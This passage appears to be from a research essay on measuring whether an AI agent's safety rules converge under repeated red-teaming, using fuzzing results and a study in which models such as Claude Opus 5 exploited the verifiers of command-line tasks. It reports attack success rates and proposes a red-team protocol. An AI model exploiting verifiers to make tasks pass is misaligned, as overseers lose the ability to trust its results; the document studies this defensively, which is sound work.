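Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries increase with computing power, using almost 300 programs and more than four years of processor time. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find the same vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, in some cases by two. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up recorded runs, which leaves out the overhead of coordinating them, so the computing power needed in practice would be higher.

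If each exploit costs twice as much to find as the last and the first costs $100, the tenth costs $51,200. This pattern matches the one-over-time law for software bugs, under which each doubling of total testing reveals about the same number of new bugs. Böhme and Falk explain it similarly, by assuming that some vulnerabilities are far rarer than others. The pattern would not hold if all vulnerabilities were equally rare, or if only one were left.

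Nobody patched the programs between discoveries in these experiments. New exploits therefore take more effort to find even when the developer does nothing, because testers keep encountering the ones they already know. To show that patches helped, a developer has to count all successful attacks, including repeats, and find that the total fell.

The effort needed to find new bugs can also drop suddenly. Security researchers who commented on the results pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut it by orders of magnitude. In a three-month run on one program, each doubling of effort revealed more in the second phase than in the first, so a developer who extrapolated from the first phase would have been too optimistic.

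### Better rules, less effort or a weaker attacker

If testers find 40 exploits in January and 10 in June, the rules may have improved, or the June testers may have been less skilled or tried less hard. Giving both groups the same number of attempts only partly controls for these differences, because people can put less thought into each attempt. A better control is to attack the January version again in June, with the same testers and budget as the June version. Human testers should not know which version they are attacking.

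These invented results, in exploits per 1,000 attempts, show how to tell the explanations apart:

| January version in January | January version in June | June version in June | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 10 | Better rules |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | Less careful or weaker attackers |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | Better rules and stronger attackers |

In the last row, comparing January's count with June's would show no progress, even though the new rules stop half of the attacks the old ones would have let through.

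The choice of attacker can matter more than the patches. Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model to harden the verifiers of 102 command-line tasks, first by moving the grading out of the agent's reach and then by patching. They tested the results with three stronger models, and these are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attacker | No help | Given published exploits | Able to read the verifier |
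|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% → 8% | 88% → 2% | 82% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% → 12% | 95% → 5% | 99% → 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% → 8% | 23% → 1% | 83% → 40% |

The same verifiers look nearly secure in the middle column and badly insecure in the last. After hardening, all three models did worse with published exploits than with no help, probably because they tried holes that no longer existed. Held-out attacks can therefore go out of date, and a developer should add new ones and let some attackers read the rules.

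Zeng and colleagues also show that a study has to include legitimate uses, because measuring only attacks can favor patches that reject more honest attempts. In one comparison, they patched each verifier only once, against up to 15 attacks. With checks for legitimate use, 94% of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts passed, and 83% of its attacks succeeded when it could read the verifier. Without the checks, attack success fell to 73%, but only 83% of honest attempts passed.

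A few failed attacks are only weak evidence that a specification is secure. Claude Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks across all the benchmarks, and after hardening it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. But an attack that works a third of the time would also fail three times in a row on about 30% of tasks. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% on one specification takes about 300 attempts.

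### A study that a developer could run

Suppose a company revises the rules for its customer-service agent every month. It could test for convergence over twelve versions as follows:

1. **Save each version.** The company keeps the rules, the model, the classifiers and the surrounding code, so that testers can attack any version again.
2. **Fix the attack budget.** Each version faces 2,000 separate sessions. Half use an open-weight model that the company stores, so the attacker stays the same all year. The other half use the strongest model available. Half of the sessions in each group include access to the rules. Human experts get 40 more hours per version, and the company counts their results separately.
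3. **Hold out some attacks.** The company randomly withholds a quarter of the new kinds of exploit from the rule writers until they have finished the next version and testers have tried these exploits on it. It patches dangerous ones immediately and drops them from the held-out set.
4. **Check legitimate uses.** Each version handles 2,000 real customer requests, plus harmless requests that resemble the exploits it blocks, such as a replacement for a broken mug.
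5. **Log every edit.** The writer records the words added and deleted, any change outside the text, and one main reason: an exploit, over-blocking, a new product, a policy change or clarity. A second person assigns a reason independently. The study of detection rules had to infer motives from the edits, and this log avoids that problem.
6. **Compare verdicts.** Judges apply each version to the same 2,000 cases, and the company counts the verdicts that differ from the previous version's. Judges also apply one version twice, to measure how often they disagree with themselves.
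7. **Retest after each new model.** When a stronger attacker appears, it attacks the first, previous and current versions. When the company replaces the agent's own model, testers run the old and new models under the same rules. When the agent gets a new tool or permission, they test it with and without the addition.

### Results to define in advance

The company should decide how to interpret the results before the first attack, because almost any set of numbers can look like progress afterward. One especially useful comparison is between versions 4 to 6 and versions 7 to 12, because with equal effort per version, each group doubles the total effort so far. Under the one-over-time law, the two groups should produce about the same number of new kinds of exploit. If new kinds keep appearing at a constant rate, the second group should produce twice as many as the first. The same comparison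 works for the net number of words added to the specification because of exploits.

| Outcome | New kinds of exploit, versions 7–12 against 4–6 | Net words added because of exploits, same comparison | Verdicts on the fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Half as many or fewer | Half as many or fewer | Under 1% change per version by the end |
| Rarer exploits, slowly growing text | About as many | About as many | Fewer changes over time |
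| Growth with no sign of a limit | About twice as many or more | About twice as many or more | Changes continue |
| Continuing alternation | Any number | Little net growth | At least 5% return to an earlier verdict in versions 7–12 |

The percentages are judgment calls and should exceed the judges' inconsistency. For convergence, over-blocking must also stay level, and the held-out attacks must fail. For alternation, attack success and over-blocking should move in opposite directions, with no lasting improvement in either. Results that fit no row are inconclusive, as are very small counts. For example, five new kinds followed by eight would fit both a constant rate and a falling one.

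Twelve versions can show that growth or alternation had not begun to stop, but not that either would continue forever. A finding of convergence is also provisional, and the company should state what would overturn it, such as a new attacker model finding as many kinds of exploit in version 12 as the stored attacker found in version 1.

Exploits that need a new tool should be counted separately, because new tools can keep the total high even if the older rules have converged.
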